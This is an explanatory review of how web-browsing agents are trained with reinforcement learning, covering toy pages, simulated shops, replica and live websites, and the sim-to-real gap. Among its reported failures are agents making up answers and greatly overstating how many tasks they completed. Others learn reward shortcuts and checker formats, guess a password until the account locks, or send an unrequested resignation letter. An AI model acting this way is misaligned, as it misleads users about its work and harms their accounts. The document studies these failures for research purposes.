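# Training web agents with reinforcement learning on simulated and live websites

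## What is a web agent, and how does reinforcement learning train one?

A web agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating a browser. Many can also read images. Given an instruction in ordinary words, the agent clicks, types and scrolls through websites until it finishes the task or gives up. General-purpose language models already have some of this skill, but small ones have rather little. Developers can improve them by training them to imitate records of successful attempts, which usually come from a stronger model. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely.

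Reinforcement learning requires an agent to make thousands of attempts. Live websites (public sites as their owners serve them, outside the researcher's control) offer real conditions, but they change, block automated visitors, and can't be reset to their state before the last attempt. Researchers therefore also train agents in scripted environments, which are websites or sets of pages that they control and can reset to a fixed starting state. Skills learned in a scripted environment may or may not carry over to live websites, and much of the difficulty comes from how the training works.

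### One task from start to finish

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, gave agents 643 tasks on 15 live websites. One task, reprinted in *WebHarbor* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is to find a vegan smoothie bowl recipe on the cooking site Allrecipes that includes bananas and leaves, has more than 20 reviews, and is rated at least four stars. If the agent also had to save the recipe to the user's account, the task would cover most of what a web agent has to do.

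The browser opens on the site's front page. The agent receives the instruction and an observation, here a screenshot and the page's address. It writes a line or two of reasoning (there is a search box, so search first) and then an action that clicks the box, types "vegan smoothie bowl" and presses Enter. The browser executes the action, the site returns a page of results, and the agent receives a new screenshot. Suppose the first recipe has 4.8 stars but only 12 reviews, which is too few. The agent scrolls down, finds a recipe with 4.4 stars and 63 reviews, opens it and clicks the heart-shaped save button. The heart turns red, and the agent writes its answer and stops.

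That complete attempt, including every observation and action, is called a rollout. The practice of writing out a thought before each action comes from ReAct, a prompting method, and later web agents have kept it. Besides helping the agent plan, the written thoughts serve as memory. The agent has to remember both conditions and the recipes it has already ruled out, but screenshots take up a lot of a model's limited input. To save space, He and colleagues kept only the last three observations, along with the full text of earlier thoughts and actions. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the current screenshot and uses the agent's written reasoning as its memory of earlier pages.

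The agent also decides when to stop, and sometimes gets this wrong. *OpenWebVoyager* (2024) describes an agent on Allrecipes that failed to find a chocolate chip cookie recipe matching its instructions and made up an answer instead.

### What the agent sees and what it can do

A page can reach the agent in three forms. The first is its HTML, which the browser organises into a tree of nested elements called the Document Object Model (DOM). This is complete but very long, and most of it concerns layout. The second is the accessibility tree, a trimmed version that keeps the elements that matter for displaying the page's contents, with each one's role (link, button, text box), text and properties. The third is a screenshot. In the HTML, the save button on the recipe page might sit under a dozen layers of formatting. In the accessibility tree it would be one line, something like "[212] button: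 Save recipe", and in the screenshot it is a small heart near the top right.

The form of the observation affects how the agent identifies the element it wants to act on. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) offers all three forms of observation and two ways to identify an element. The agent can give the element's number, as in "click [1582]", or its screen coordinates. With numbers, the model only has to choose from a list. To give coordinates, it must locate the element visually, but this works on any page, regardless of how the page is coded.

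Early agents read only text. A later agent, built by He and colleagues, used screenshots with numbered boxes drawn around everything clickable, along with the text of those elements. The agent, an off-the-shelf GPT-4 model with no extra training, completed 59.1% of the tasks, against 40.1% for a version that read only the accessibility tree. The text version did slightly better on Allrecipes, probably because recipe pages are dense with words that the model struggled to read from an image. But Ning, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Survey of WebAgents* that text is verbose and varies from site to site, which hurts generalisation. For that reason, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Weblica*, drop page code and train on plain screenshots and web addresses.

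The available actions differ little between systems. Yang and colleagues give their agent 13: click, hover, drag, type, press keys, scroll, go to an address, go back, wait, open a tab, switch tabs, close a tab, and finish with an answer. After each action, their software compares the page with its previous state and gives the agent a short note on what happened. A note might record that a field now holds "New York, NY" although the agent typed something else, or that the page did not move when the agent scrolled.

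### The decision process in symbols

Those notes are useful because a screenshot leaves so much out. The standard way to describe this situation mathematically is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its main parts are these:

- The state, s_t, is everything about the site and the browser at step t that affects what can happen next.
- The observation, o_t, is the part of this that reaches the agent.
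- The action, a_t, is what the agent does.
- The transition function, T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), gives the probability of each possible next state after action a_t in state s_t.
- The reward, R, is a number that scores the outcome. In web training it usually arrives once, at the end of the rollout: 1 for success and 0 for failure.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees the observation o_t but not the state s_t. One observation does not determine the state, so the agent chooses its action based on the history h_t, which contains the instruction and all observations and actions so far. Its policy, π(a_t | h_t), assigns a probability to each possible action given that history. For a web agent, the policy is the language model, and the action is text that the model generates. Training adjusts the model's weights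 to increase the expected reward. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition, which adds a function that produces observations from states and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The agent cannot see all of a website's state. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats the database as the state of a web application and the page as only a view of it. On the recipe site, the database holds the user's list of saved recipes. The red heart is evidence that the list has a new entry, but the browser may have coloured the heart before the server refused the request, perhaps because the login had expired. The agent also cannot see whether the site has marked it as a bot, or what other visitors are changing at the same moment.

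Scripted environments and live websites differ in their transition functions. In *WebArena* the function is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always gives the same result. On a live website, the same click can lead to a results page one day and to a pop-up or a bot check the next. An agent can learn to handle fixed probabilities, such as a pop-up that appears one time in ten, but the probabilities shift as owners redesign pages and replace content. This change over time in what a site shows or how it responds to the same action is called non-stationarity.

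### Imitation first, then reward

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce recordings of successful attempts. At each step, the model sees the history so far and learns to produce the reasoning and action that came next in the recording. The number of recordings varies widely. Yang and colleagues used 412 from 70 websites, all generated by a much larger open model, while Kar and colleagues used 51,700.

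Pandya and colleagues argue that SFT alone can improve an agent only so far, because a recording without mistakes never shows how to recover from one. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't work if the model never completes a task, since it then never earns a reward to learn from. The SFT stage is largely meant to train the model until it sometimes succeeds.

The model then attempts each task several times, with enough randomness in its choices that the attempts differ. If the researcher owns the site's database, a program called a verifier can score each attempt by checking the stored data. The verifiers in *WebHarbor* compare a snapshot of the database from before the agent starts with one from after it finishes. For the recipe task, the saved list should gain only the correct recipe. Researchers still have to decide what counts as success. *WebHarbor*'s verifiers reject unrelated changes,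 so the attempt fails if the agent also saves a second recipe by accident. Pandya and colleagues also compare snapshots, but they would pass that attempt because they allow extra changes as long as the required one is there. They also use a language model for the last comparison, so that an answer of $288 matches a stored $287.62.

On a live website there is no database to inspect, so a second model, called a judge model, decides from screenshots and the answer whether the agent completed the task. Yang and colleagues give their judge the instruction, the final answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots. In one of their examples, the agent had to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. It searched a health directory, filtered for five stars and named a dentist 0.2 miles away. The judge marked the attempt a failure because the screenshots showed that the search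 had stayed centred on the town of Quincy, Washington, and had never used the zip code.

Judges are not always that accurate. GPT-4V agreed with human graders on 85.3% of attempts in a study by He and colleagues. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more careful judge, which lists the task's key requirements and then picks out the screenshots relevant to them. It ignores the agent's final answer because agents make things up there. This judge reached about 85% agreement on a harder set of tasks. Kar and colleagues report 88% for the judge that supplies their training reward. A judge that sees only screenshots would also have trouble with the red heart, because the screenshots look like success even if the server refused the request.

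### Turning scores into updates

The last stage changes the model's weights. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt should go and measures each attempt against the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. It takes a group of attempts at the same task and measures each against the rest. The advantage of attempt i is

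A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

where R_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group.

If the agent tries the recipe task eight times and succeeds three times, the rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 3/8 = 0.375. The variance is (3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375²) / 8 = 0.234, so the standard deviation is 0.484. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failed one gets −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77. The update raises the probability of the text the model produced in successful attempts and lowers it for failed ones. A clipping rule keeps the updates small. With a 20% limit, for example, raising the probability of a word in a successful attempt stops improving the training objective once that probability is 20% above its value when the agent made the attempt.

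Rare successes count for more. Had only one attempt in eight succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches nothing. This is why tasks of middling difficulty are the useful ones. Pandya and colleagues ran their starting model four times on each candidate task and kept only those it solved once, twice or three times. (They also leave out the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of the method do.)

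Every step in a rollout shares the same advantage. If the agent visits the dessert section before finding the smoothie bowl, a successful attempt gives the detour as much credit as the useful steps, and this tends to average out only over many groups. Scoring errors matter for a similar reason. If the judge wrongly passes one of the five failures, the group has four successes, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the false success gets an advantage of +1 instead of −0.77. With 88% agreement between judge and humans, they would disagree on about one score in a group of eight on average. Random errors mostly slow learning down. A consistent error, such as favoring confident answers, is worse because the agent can learn to exploit it.

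### Where the training can take place

This training works on any set of pages that accepts an action and returns a result, and researchers have tried many kinds. Toy pages, such as those in MiniWoB++, are small test pages with a simple form or a few buttons. Self-hosted applications are real open-source programs, such as a web shop or discussion forum, that researchers fill with sample data and run on their own machines. A replica is a working copy of a particular real website that researchers also control. A synthetic website is equally functional but is invented for training and not modelled on any single real site. To make a recorded site, researchers store a real site's network traffic and play it back offline. A world model predicts the page that would follow an action, so it needs no website.

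| Setting | Can researchers reset it? | Can a program check success exactly? | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy pages | Yes | Yes | Only where the designer builds in variation |
| Self-hosted applications | Yes | Mostly; some free-form answers need a model to compare them | No |
| Replicas | Yes | Yes, from the database | Not unless someone rebuilds them |
| Synthetic websites | Yes | Yes if there is a database behind the pages; otherwise a judge model decides | No |
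| Recorded sites | Yes, by replaying from the start | Rarely; the recording holds pages, not the site's database | No |
| World models | Yes, by starting again from the same page | No; there is no stored data to check | Predictions can differ from one run to the next |
| Live websites | No | Rarely; a judge model usually decides | Yes, even during a task |

The third column describes what is possible, which is not always what researchers do. The *WebHarbor* team wrote a verifier for each task but trained their agent on a judge model's scores, recording the verifiers' results only as a diagnostic. They wanted a fair comparison with an agent that had trained on live websites, where a judge was the only option. The synthetic websites of Kar and colleagues have no server, so a judge scores the agent's attempts there too.

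Four benchmarks supply most of the test results:

- WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and programs check most of the outcomes.
- WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites; Yang and colleagues, among others, use a 595-task version without the tasks that had become impossible.
- Online-Mind2Web, from Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites.
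- DeepShop has 150 shopping tasks on live websites, each with several conditions on the product.

Most tasks in the three live benchmarks involve looking something up, such as finding the smoothie bowl, rather than using an account, such as saving the bowl to one. *WebHarbor* reports that none of the Online-Mind2Web tasks requires a login and only one of the original WebVoyager tasks explicitly asks for one.

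The sim-to-real gap is the loss in performance when an agent trained in a scripted environment is used on live websites. It is hard to measure because agents that never trained on a copy also score lower on live websites. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 74.7% on *WebHarbor*'s replicas of the 15 WebVoyager sites and 55.9% on the live benchmark. It had not trained on the replicas, and *WebHarbor* attributes the difference to changed content and blocked access. A similar drop in an agent trained on replicas would therefore be weak evidence that its training had missed something. A better test would train two agents from the same starting point, one on copies and the other on live websites, and run both on the same live tasks.

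## What did training on toy pages and simulated shops show?

Researchers were training web agents with reinforcement learning years before large language models could operate a browser. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform on which agents used websites through mouse and keyboard actions. Its best-known part, MiniWoB, is a set of small test pages, each 160 by 210 pixels and paired with a short instruction, such as to tick certain boxes or forward an email.

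Shi and colleagues also wanted tasks on real websites, but those change too often for repeatable experiments, so they used an early kind of recorded site. Crowdworkers wrote questions and showed how to answer them on real sites while software saved the traffic. The recording held only what the crowdworkers' clicks had requested, so an agent that tried a different route could need pages that weren't saved. Researchers have since revived the idea with better recording tools.

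The 2017 agents learned some of the tasks but performed far worse than people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, the developers of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent trace their project to this work and codenamed its computer-use part "World of Bits 2".

### When random attempts never succeed

An agent with no web skills can earn its first reward only by luck. The hardest task in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) was the flight search form from Alaska Airlines' mobile site, which has over 200 page elements and takes at least 11 actions to complete. Liu, Guu and colleagues calculated that an agent acting at random had less than one chance in 10^20 of earning any reward on this task, even with partial credit for some correct fields.

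The usual remedy was to have agents imitate demonstrations first, but a network trained on only a few tends to memorise them. Liu and colleagues saw agents press "Submit" before ticking all the boxes, probably because every demonstration included that click while the boxes to tick varied. Other agents ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly.

They used the demonstrations to narrow the search instead. Their software turns a recording of someone forwarding an email into many possible workflows, which are sequences of loose constraints such as "click an email title, click a Forward button, type an address into a text box, click Send". At each step the explorer picks a constraint and then a random action that satisfies it. Suppose a task takes four clicks on pages with 50 elements. Random clicking succeeds once in 50^4 = 6.25 million attempts, or once in 5^4 = 625 if the constraints leave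 five elements at each step.

The explorer learns which constraints tend to earn rewards, but it doesn't take the page as input, so it can't become a good agent itself. A separate network that does take the page as input learns from the explorer's stored successful attempts and from its own attempts. On an email task, this network succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 43% for imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning and 3% for the explorer alone. With 10 demonstrations, the new method also beat imitation followed by ordinary reinforcement learning with 1,000 demonstrations on every task in that comparison. The new method still failed completely when the agent had to act on every matching post in a social media feed.

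Several of these tasks came from MiniWoB++, an extended set that Liu and colleagues released with the paper. The extension added longer tasks, instructions that use synonyms, and forms whose layout or field order varies at random. This variation is mild, since the designer fixes its range in advance and the agent can practise on all of it.

On the original flight form, the method earned an average reward of 0.97 from a single demonstration, while Shi and colleagues' method earned 0.57 from about 80. Liu and colleagues had copied the form into their own software, replaced the airline's server with a JavaScript function, and frozen the date at March 1, 2017. They concluded that the method could handle long tasks on real-world websites. Although the result is good evidence that an agent can learn a long form, it is weak evidence of how the agent would perform on the airline's live site.

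Toy pages soon became less challenging. *Learning to Navigate the Web* reports 100% success on several of the difficult tasks without human demonstrations, using a method that generates its own practice instructions. MiniWoB++ remains a starting point. OpenEnv's *BrowserGym Environment* offers more than 100 of its tasks for training and more realistic sites for evaluation.

### A shop with a million products

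In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) moved from single pages to a whole simulated shop. They filled it with 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon and paid crowdworkers to write 12,087 shopping instructions. The shop has four kinds of page (search, results, item and item details), and the agent either types a search or chooses a button from a list. The search engine always returns the same results for the same query.

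When the agent buys something, a program scores the purchase:

r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

Attributes are properties such as "waterproof", which the shop stores but hides from the agent. Options are choices such as colour and size. "Price met" is 1 if the product costs no more than the limit and 0 otherwise. The factor r_type is 1 for the right type of product and falls towards 0 for the wrong one. This lowers the reward for choosing butter when the task asks for plant-based meat, even though both are "cruelty-free".

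One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. It specifies two attributes, one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that meets the other requirements but doesn't select the colour gets a reward of (2 + 0 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. The paper reports the average reward times 100 as the score, and counts a purchase as a success only if its reward is exactly 1.

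The agent combined two small language models, one to write searches and one to choose buttons. Both first learned to imitate people from 1,012 recorded shopping sessions. Reinforcement learning then trained only the model that chose buttons, because earlier work suggested that this training could degrade the text written by the search model.

Most of the improvement over a simple rule came from imitation learning. The rule, which searches for the whole instruction and buys the first result, scored 45.6 and succeeded 9.6% of the time. The imitation agent scored 59.9 and succeeded 29.1% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised the score to 62.4, but the success rate fell slightly to 28.7%. An agent trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse than the rule.

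After training, the agent visited fewer than five pages per attempt on average, down from 9.4. It matched fewer of the requested options, such as colour, but did better on attributes, product type and price. The reward formula probably encouraged this haste, because training maximised the average reward and an agent that left the colour unselected lost only part of the reward for that attempt.

### The test on Amazon and eBay

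Yao and colleagues then ran the agents on Amazon and eBay with no further training. They used 100 of the test instructions and scored the purchases by hand with the same formula. Each cell below gives the score, then the success rate.

| Shopper | Simulated shop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 45.6 / 9.6% | 45.8 / 19% | 31.7 / 7% |
| Imitation | 59.9 / 29.1% | 61.5 / 27% | 58.2 / 21% |
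| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 / 28.7% | 65.9 / 25% | 62.3 / 21% |
| People (in the simulated shop, the best crowdworkers) | 82.1 / 59.6% | 88.2 / 65% | 79.7 / 40% |

The way the agents reached the sites helps explain why there is hardly any sim-to-real gap in these numbers. A script fetched each live page through a scraping service, extracted the title, price, options and other details, and rebuilt them as a WebShop page. It then listed the buttons the agent could choose and translated the agent's choice back into a web address. Only searching and opening an item reached the live site, because the script handled selecting an option and pressing "buy" itself.

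The agent therefore never saw a live page, so it didn't have to handle unfamiliar layouts, adverts, logins or pop-ups. The test covered only the shopping itself, with products the agent had not seen and search engines it had not trained on. The agent's shopping skill carried over, even to eBay, which had not supplied the training products.

The trained agents' lead over the rule shrank on Amazon. The agent trained with reinforcement learning beat the rule's success rate by 19 points in the simulator, 6 on Amazon and 14 on eBay. Yao and colleagues think Amazon's better search engine helped the rule. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation still gave slightly higher scores on both sites than imitation alone. The two methods' success rates on Amazon differed by two points, or two purchases out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

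### Training on self-hosted sites

The next step was to give agents whole websites to operate, as WebArena does. Zhou and colleagues chose which kinds of site to include after sorting about 200 examples from their own browsing histories.

Unlike WebShop, WebArena has user accounts with their own histories and permissions, several browser tabs, and tasks that span sites. One task is to find Pittsburgh's art museums in an encyclopedia, plan a route between them on a map, and write the route into a file on the code-hosting site. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks, while people completed 78.24%. By 2025 OpenAI's o3, without any training on the sites, completed 39.4% of WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks with corrected checking programs.

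WebArena came with tests but no training tasks. For *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) had roughly 1,000 instructions with demonstrations. They considered this far too few, so after each phase of training they had a language model write variations on the tasks the agent had failed. They kept the variations to which a second network, trained to predict success, gave an estimated value between 0.05 and 0.75, and used GPT-4o to remove tasks that were impossible on the sites.

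The new tasks had no checking programs, so a trained judge model labelled each attempt a success or failure based on the instruction, the list of actions and the final page. Training on new tasks can erase old skills. To limit this, Qi and colleagues penalised large departures from the previous phase's agent and added some of the agent's earlier successes to the training data, leaving out actions that had become too easy or were still too hard.

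On WebArena-Lite, WebRL took the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 4.8% to 42.4%, and the larger 70-billion version reached 49.1%. These gains include an initial imitation stage. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, report the two stages separately:

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5% | 20.6% | 44.8% |

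Wei and colleagues use a simpler method than WebRL. The agent first imitates 9,460 recorded attempts, then practises on the 647 WebArena tasks outside the test set. WebArena's checking programs provide the reward, and a version of GRPO updates the model. When they skipped imitation with the 3-billion-parameter model, its success rate fell slightly below the 6.1% it had before training. It kept producing malformed actions and almost never earned a reward, the same problem Liu and colleagues had faced in 2018.

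The gains from reinforcement learning are much larger than in WebShop, but small differences between methods mean little on 165 tasks. WebAgent-R1 beat WebRL by only four tasks with the same Llama model. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that WebRL's released model scored 38.8% when retested, instead of 42.4%.

Yang and colleagues have since used the same two-stage method on live websites. The models have also become larger. *OpAgent* (2026) applies online reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter model that takes images as input, and leaves WebArena-specific hints out of the training prompts.

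### What the settings had in common

All these agents were trained on very few sites and, except in the WebShop transfer test, tested on the same ones. Zhou and colleagues also produced WebArena's tasks from 241 templates by changing details such as names, so many of the 165 test tasks probably closely resemble some of the 647 training tasks. An agent could therefore gain a lot by learning where one particular shop keeps its sales reports, which would be of little use on other sites.

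The content stayed fixed too, and the pages were easy to read. WebShop reduced its pages to plain text and a list of buttons. WebRL and WebAgent-R1 worked from the HTML of a few applications whose code didn't change during training. An agent can learn to rely on such regularities without lowering its test score.

The programs that calculated the reward sometimes scored correct work too low. When Yao and colleagues rescored 100 purchases by their best crowdworkers, the average rose from 81.5 to 89.9, mainly because the program had missed synonyms, such as "easy carry" for "lightweight". Gan, He and colleagues (*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, 2026) reviewed the failed attempts of GPT-5.5 agents and found that the checking programs had wrongly rejected attempts at 9 to 14 of the 165 tasks, depending on the set-up. Often the answer was right but in the wrong format. They didn't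 review the attempts that passed, so the number of false successes is unknown. Agents trained on these programs' scores can learn the format the programs accept, which may account for part of the gains on WebArena-Lite.

Resets also posed some difficulty. Wei and colleagues gave each parallel attempt its own browser and cookies, but *WEBSERV* (2025) notes that the attempts could share one web server. If one agent deletes a product review while another is counting reviews, the second can fail even if it made no mistake.

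## Why can an agent that succeeds on scripted pages fail on live ones?

An agent that can do a task can still fail when something interrupts it. In the talk *From RL to Real Life* (AI Engineer, 2026), Amazon AGI Lab researcher Gaurav Mishra showed two attempts from early training runs in which the agent had to enter and submit an expense. In one, it typed the right amount and clicked the button, but the login had expired and a sign-in page appeared. The agent didn't have the password, so it kept guessing until the site locked the account. In the other, it clicked a Submit button in an advertisement instead of the one for the expense, landed on another website and began filling in personal details.

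Scripted environments usually leave out such interruptions. These omissions affect every part of the decision process, and each can teach the agent a habit that fails on live websites. The claim that omissions cause these habits is mostly inference, because researchers have measured how agents cope with disturbances mainly in general-purpose models rather than in agents trained on undisturbed pages.

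### What the agent sees

Live pages show cookie banners, advertisements, pop-ups and recommendations that depend on who is visiting. Site owners also test layouts by giving different visitors different versions of the same page. Two attempts at the same task can therefore start from different screens.

On a page that never varies, the agent can learn where a button is instead of what it is for. If it has learned that Search is always the first button, it will click the wrong one when a cookie banner puts an Accept button above Search.

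Live pages also make it harder to rely on a single form of observation. In Mishra's example, the word "sponsored" was part of the advertisement's image, so it appeared in the screenshot but not in the DOM, and an agent reading only the DOM would miss it. A screenshot, in turn, can miss content further down the page. An agent trained on tidy pages, where either source is enough, gains little from comparing them.

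### How the site responds

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) provides replicas of 11 well-known websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Uber, with fixed prices, availability and dates so that the same action always has the same result. The agent starts logged in, and the replicas have no bot detection or CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from programs). These choices make experiments repeatable, but they also mean that an agent trained there would never encounter an expired session. Researchers can reintroduce some problems, for instance by lengthening the loading delay or making the ride-hailing site fail to find a driver.

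On a live website, a click may lead to a half-loaded page, a server error or a redirect to a sign-in form. An agent trained on pages that always load fully may conclude from a missing button that the site lacks the feature, when it only needed to wait for the page to finish loading.

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, tested this by placing a proxy, a program that can alter web traffic, between the agent and the site. The proxy introduced three faults:

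- a connection problem, with a ten-second delay and an error page in place of the normal one;
- a server error;
- a ten-second delay to the page's scripts, which leaves some images or buttons broken or missing.

A person would refresh the page in all three cases. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed significantly fewer tasks on WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager when the proxy added faults. The sites and instructions stayed the same, so the drop on the scripted sites is good evidence that the faults caused it. Kara and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to refresh after an error. This kind of missing behavior may be fairly easy to add if someone has foreseen the fault.

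### Actions that don't work

Live sites sometimes ignore a click or change what the agent has typed. Even scripted sites can do this by accident. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin et al., 2026) generates synthetic websites automatically and has an agent check that each task is solvable. On a wedding venue site, this agent entered the date as 2026-05-16, but the review page showed the date as "0516-02-02", a venue price of $0 and a total of $7,920 instead of $11,440. The agent noticed and went back to re-enter the date, but an agent that assumed every action had worked would have confirmed the booking.

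Garg and colleagues observed an agent that was told to buy two items on their replica of Amazon. It added the first to the cart but failed to add the second, then checked out with only one. The cart showed the mistake, but the agent relied on its memory of what it had tried to do.

Other actions fail because the agent has hardly practised them. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the skills needed for 15,700 tasks from four benchmarks, including WebArena and WebVoyager. Only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging, which a live shop's price slider may require. They also tested ten open-weight agents on 65 synthetic websites, and none passed more than 24% of the dragging steps. Agents specialised for web or computer use were worse at dragging than general models, although they were better at common actions such as typing. The test included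 few dragging steps, so the individual scores are imprecise, but dragging was the weakest skill for all ten agents.

### No way back to the start

Scripted environments are reset between attempts, so one attempt doesn't affect the next. Garg and colleagues' replicas return to their starting state when the browser visits a special address, and *WebHarbor* resets a site in about seven seconds. On a live website, each attempt starts with whatever the last one left behind, such as an item in the cart, a second booking or a locked account.

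Resets limit the consequences of a wrong guess to one failed attempt. If a right guess earns the full reward, training can favour guessing a password over asking the user for it. Training software also often restarts the attempt when the connection or browser fails, so the agent never has to recover from these errors.

Mishra's team instead passes such errors to the agent, which has to refresh, go back, wait, give up or ask the user for help. In a later attempt at the expense task, the agent chose the real Submit button. When the sign-in page appeared, it handed control to a second model playing the user, which entered the password. The agent then recognised that the expense form still held the right amount and submitted it. This is a single demonstration, and AI Engineer gives no success rates for before or after the training change.

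### Knowing whether it worked

On a live website, neither researchers scoring an attempt nor an agent working for a user can check the site's stored data. The agent must decide from the page alone whether a booking went through. If the last click always took effect in training, the agent may have learned to stop right after it without looking for a confirmation.

A reward based on the final result also reinforces shortcuts that reach it. The building instructions for *WebHarbor* list several that can appear in a copied site, such as a search that returns only one product, a title that contains the answer, or a sort order that always puts the right item first. An agent could get the full reward by opening the first result, which works poorly on the real Amazon. The instructions therefore require at least five near misses for each task, such as a product that is right except for its price.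 Garg and colleagues note that WebArena also has shortcuts that real sites lack.

A verifier that allows extra changes can also miss harm. In Mishra's example, an agent files the expense report correctly but also sends the chief executive an unwanted resignation letter.

### Tasks that expire

One WebVoyager task is to compare business-class flights from Lisbon to Singapore on March 15, 2024. No airline sells that flight any more, and other tasks expire when a shop drops a product or a site removes a page. Scripted environments avoid this by freezing the date and the stock.

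Scripted sites also tend to include only solvable tasks. Yuan and colleagues generated 1,260 tasks and kept the 934 that their checking agent could complete. This filtering is sensible for a benchmark, but an agent trained only on solvable tasks never earns a reward for reporting that a task is impossible, and may learn that any answer is better than none. REAL deliberately includes a few impossible tasks, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist.

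### How often live websites get in the way

In the *WebHarbor* team's experiments, published in November 2026, bot detection blocked about 38% of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, and website changes had made 22% of the 643 WebVoyager tasks outdated. Yuan and colleagues cite two studies that found similar decay in Mind2Web, an earlier collection of tasks on real websites. One found that 12% of a sample had expired within a year, and the other that nearly half the tasks were outdated within two years.

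The share of blocked tasks depends heavily on the set-up. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) measured 10,000 websites with four browser configurations. Between 7% and 15% of sites gave the automated browser something other than their normal page, and bot detection accounted for 82% of these cases. An agent loads many pages during a task, so more than 15% of tasks can fail this way even if fewer than 15% of sites block the agent.

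Blocking depended on which company delivers a site's pages, not on how popular the site is. If one of these companies blocks an agent, the agent could therefore lose access to a group of sites at once, and trying a wider range of popular and obscure sites wouldn't correct for this.

Sites also block agents inconsistently. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) notes that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary show CAPTCHAs intermittently. When *WebHarbor* compared three agents on Online-Mind2Web, only 139 of the 300 tasks had a valid attempt from all three. If the same 38% of tasks had failed for each agent and nothing else had gone wrong, 186 would have remained.

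### Adding one disturbance at a time

On a live website, several things can go wrong at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, built ten synthetic websites with 149 tasks and ran each task in seven versions. One version had no disturbance. The others each added one:

- Cluttered code: the page's code contains decoy elements, broken-up text and altered attributes.
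- Distorted layout: text changes size, and elements rotate or move.
- Failed actions: each click or text entry has a 35% chance of doing nothing.
- Pop-ups: windows interrupt the task, with varying messages and ways to respond.
- Announced double-click: some buttons need a double-click, and the page explains this.
- Unannounced double-click: the same buttons need a double-click, but a single click only selects them and the page gives no explanation.

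Programs checked whether the agent had reached milestones in each task. The table gives the percentage of milestones reached without disturbance, then the percentage points lost under each disturbance.

| Model | Undisturbed | Cluttered code | Distorted layout | Failed actions | Pop-ups | Announced double-click | Unannounced double-click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4 | −3.5 | −6.6 | −7.4 | −11.1 | −23.1 | −27.7 |
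| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −8.0 | −10.3 | −19.9 | −30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5 | −5.1 | −11.8 | −10.0 | −12.3 | −25.9 | −32.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5 | −5.9 | −6.4 | −10.0 | −15.7 | −26.5 | −32.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | −3.5 | −13.4 | −7.3 | −12.7 | −16.0 | −26.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.7 | −3.5 | −7.8 | −9.3 | −11.8 | −26.2 | −27.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 46.7 | −4.6 | −8.4 | −6.6 | −8.7 | −25.9 | −26.2 |
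| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | −2.1 | −4.5 | −3.3 | −4.5 | −17.0 | −18.9 |

Computer science graduate students passed every milestone in every version, so none of the disturbances made a task impossible. They needed 7.0 steps on average without disturbance and 10.3 when actions failed at random. If each action works 65% of the time, a seven-step task should take about 7 / 0.65 = 10.8 steps, so the students' extra steps are about what retrying failed actions would produce. The models were allowed up to 100 steps, which was enough for them to retry too.

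Retrying is the wrong response when the site's rules have changed. When the site required an unannounced double-click, 96% of attempts included the same action at least twice in a row, and one agent repeated an action 92 times. The agent has to work out from the page whether a click failed by chance or will never work. Agents also became worse at judging their own success. In the worst case, they reported completing 5.3 times as many tasks as they had.

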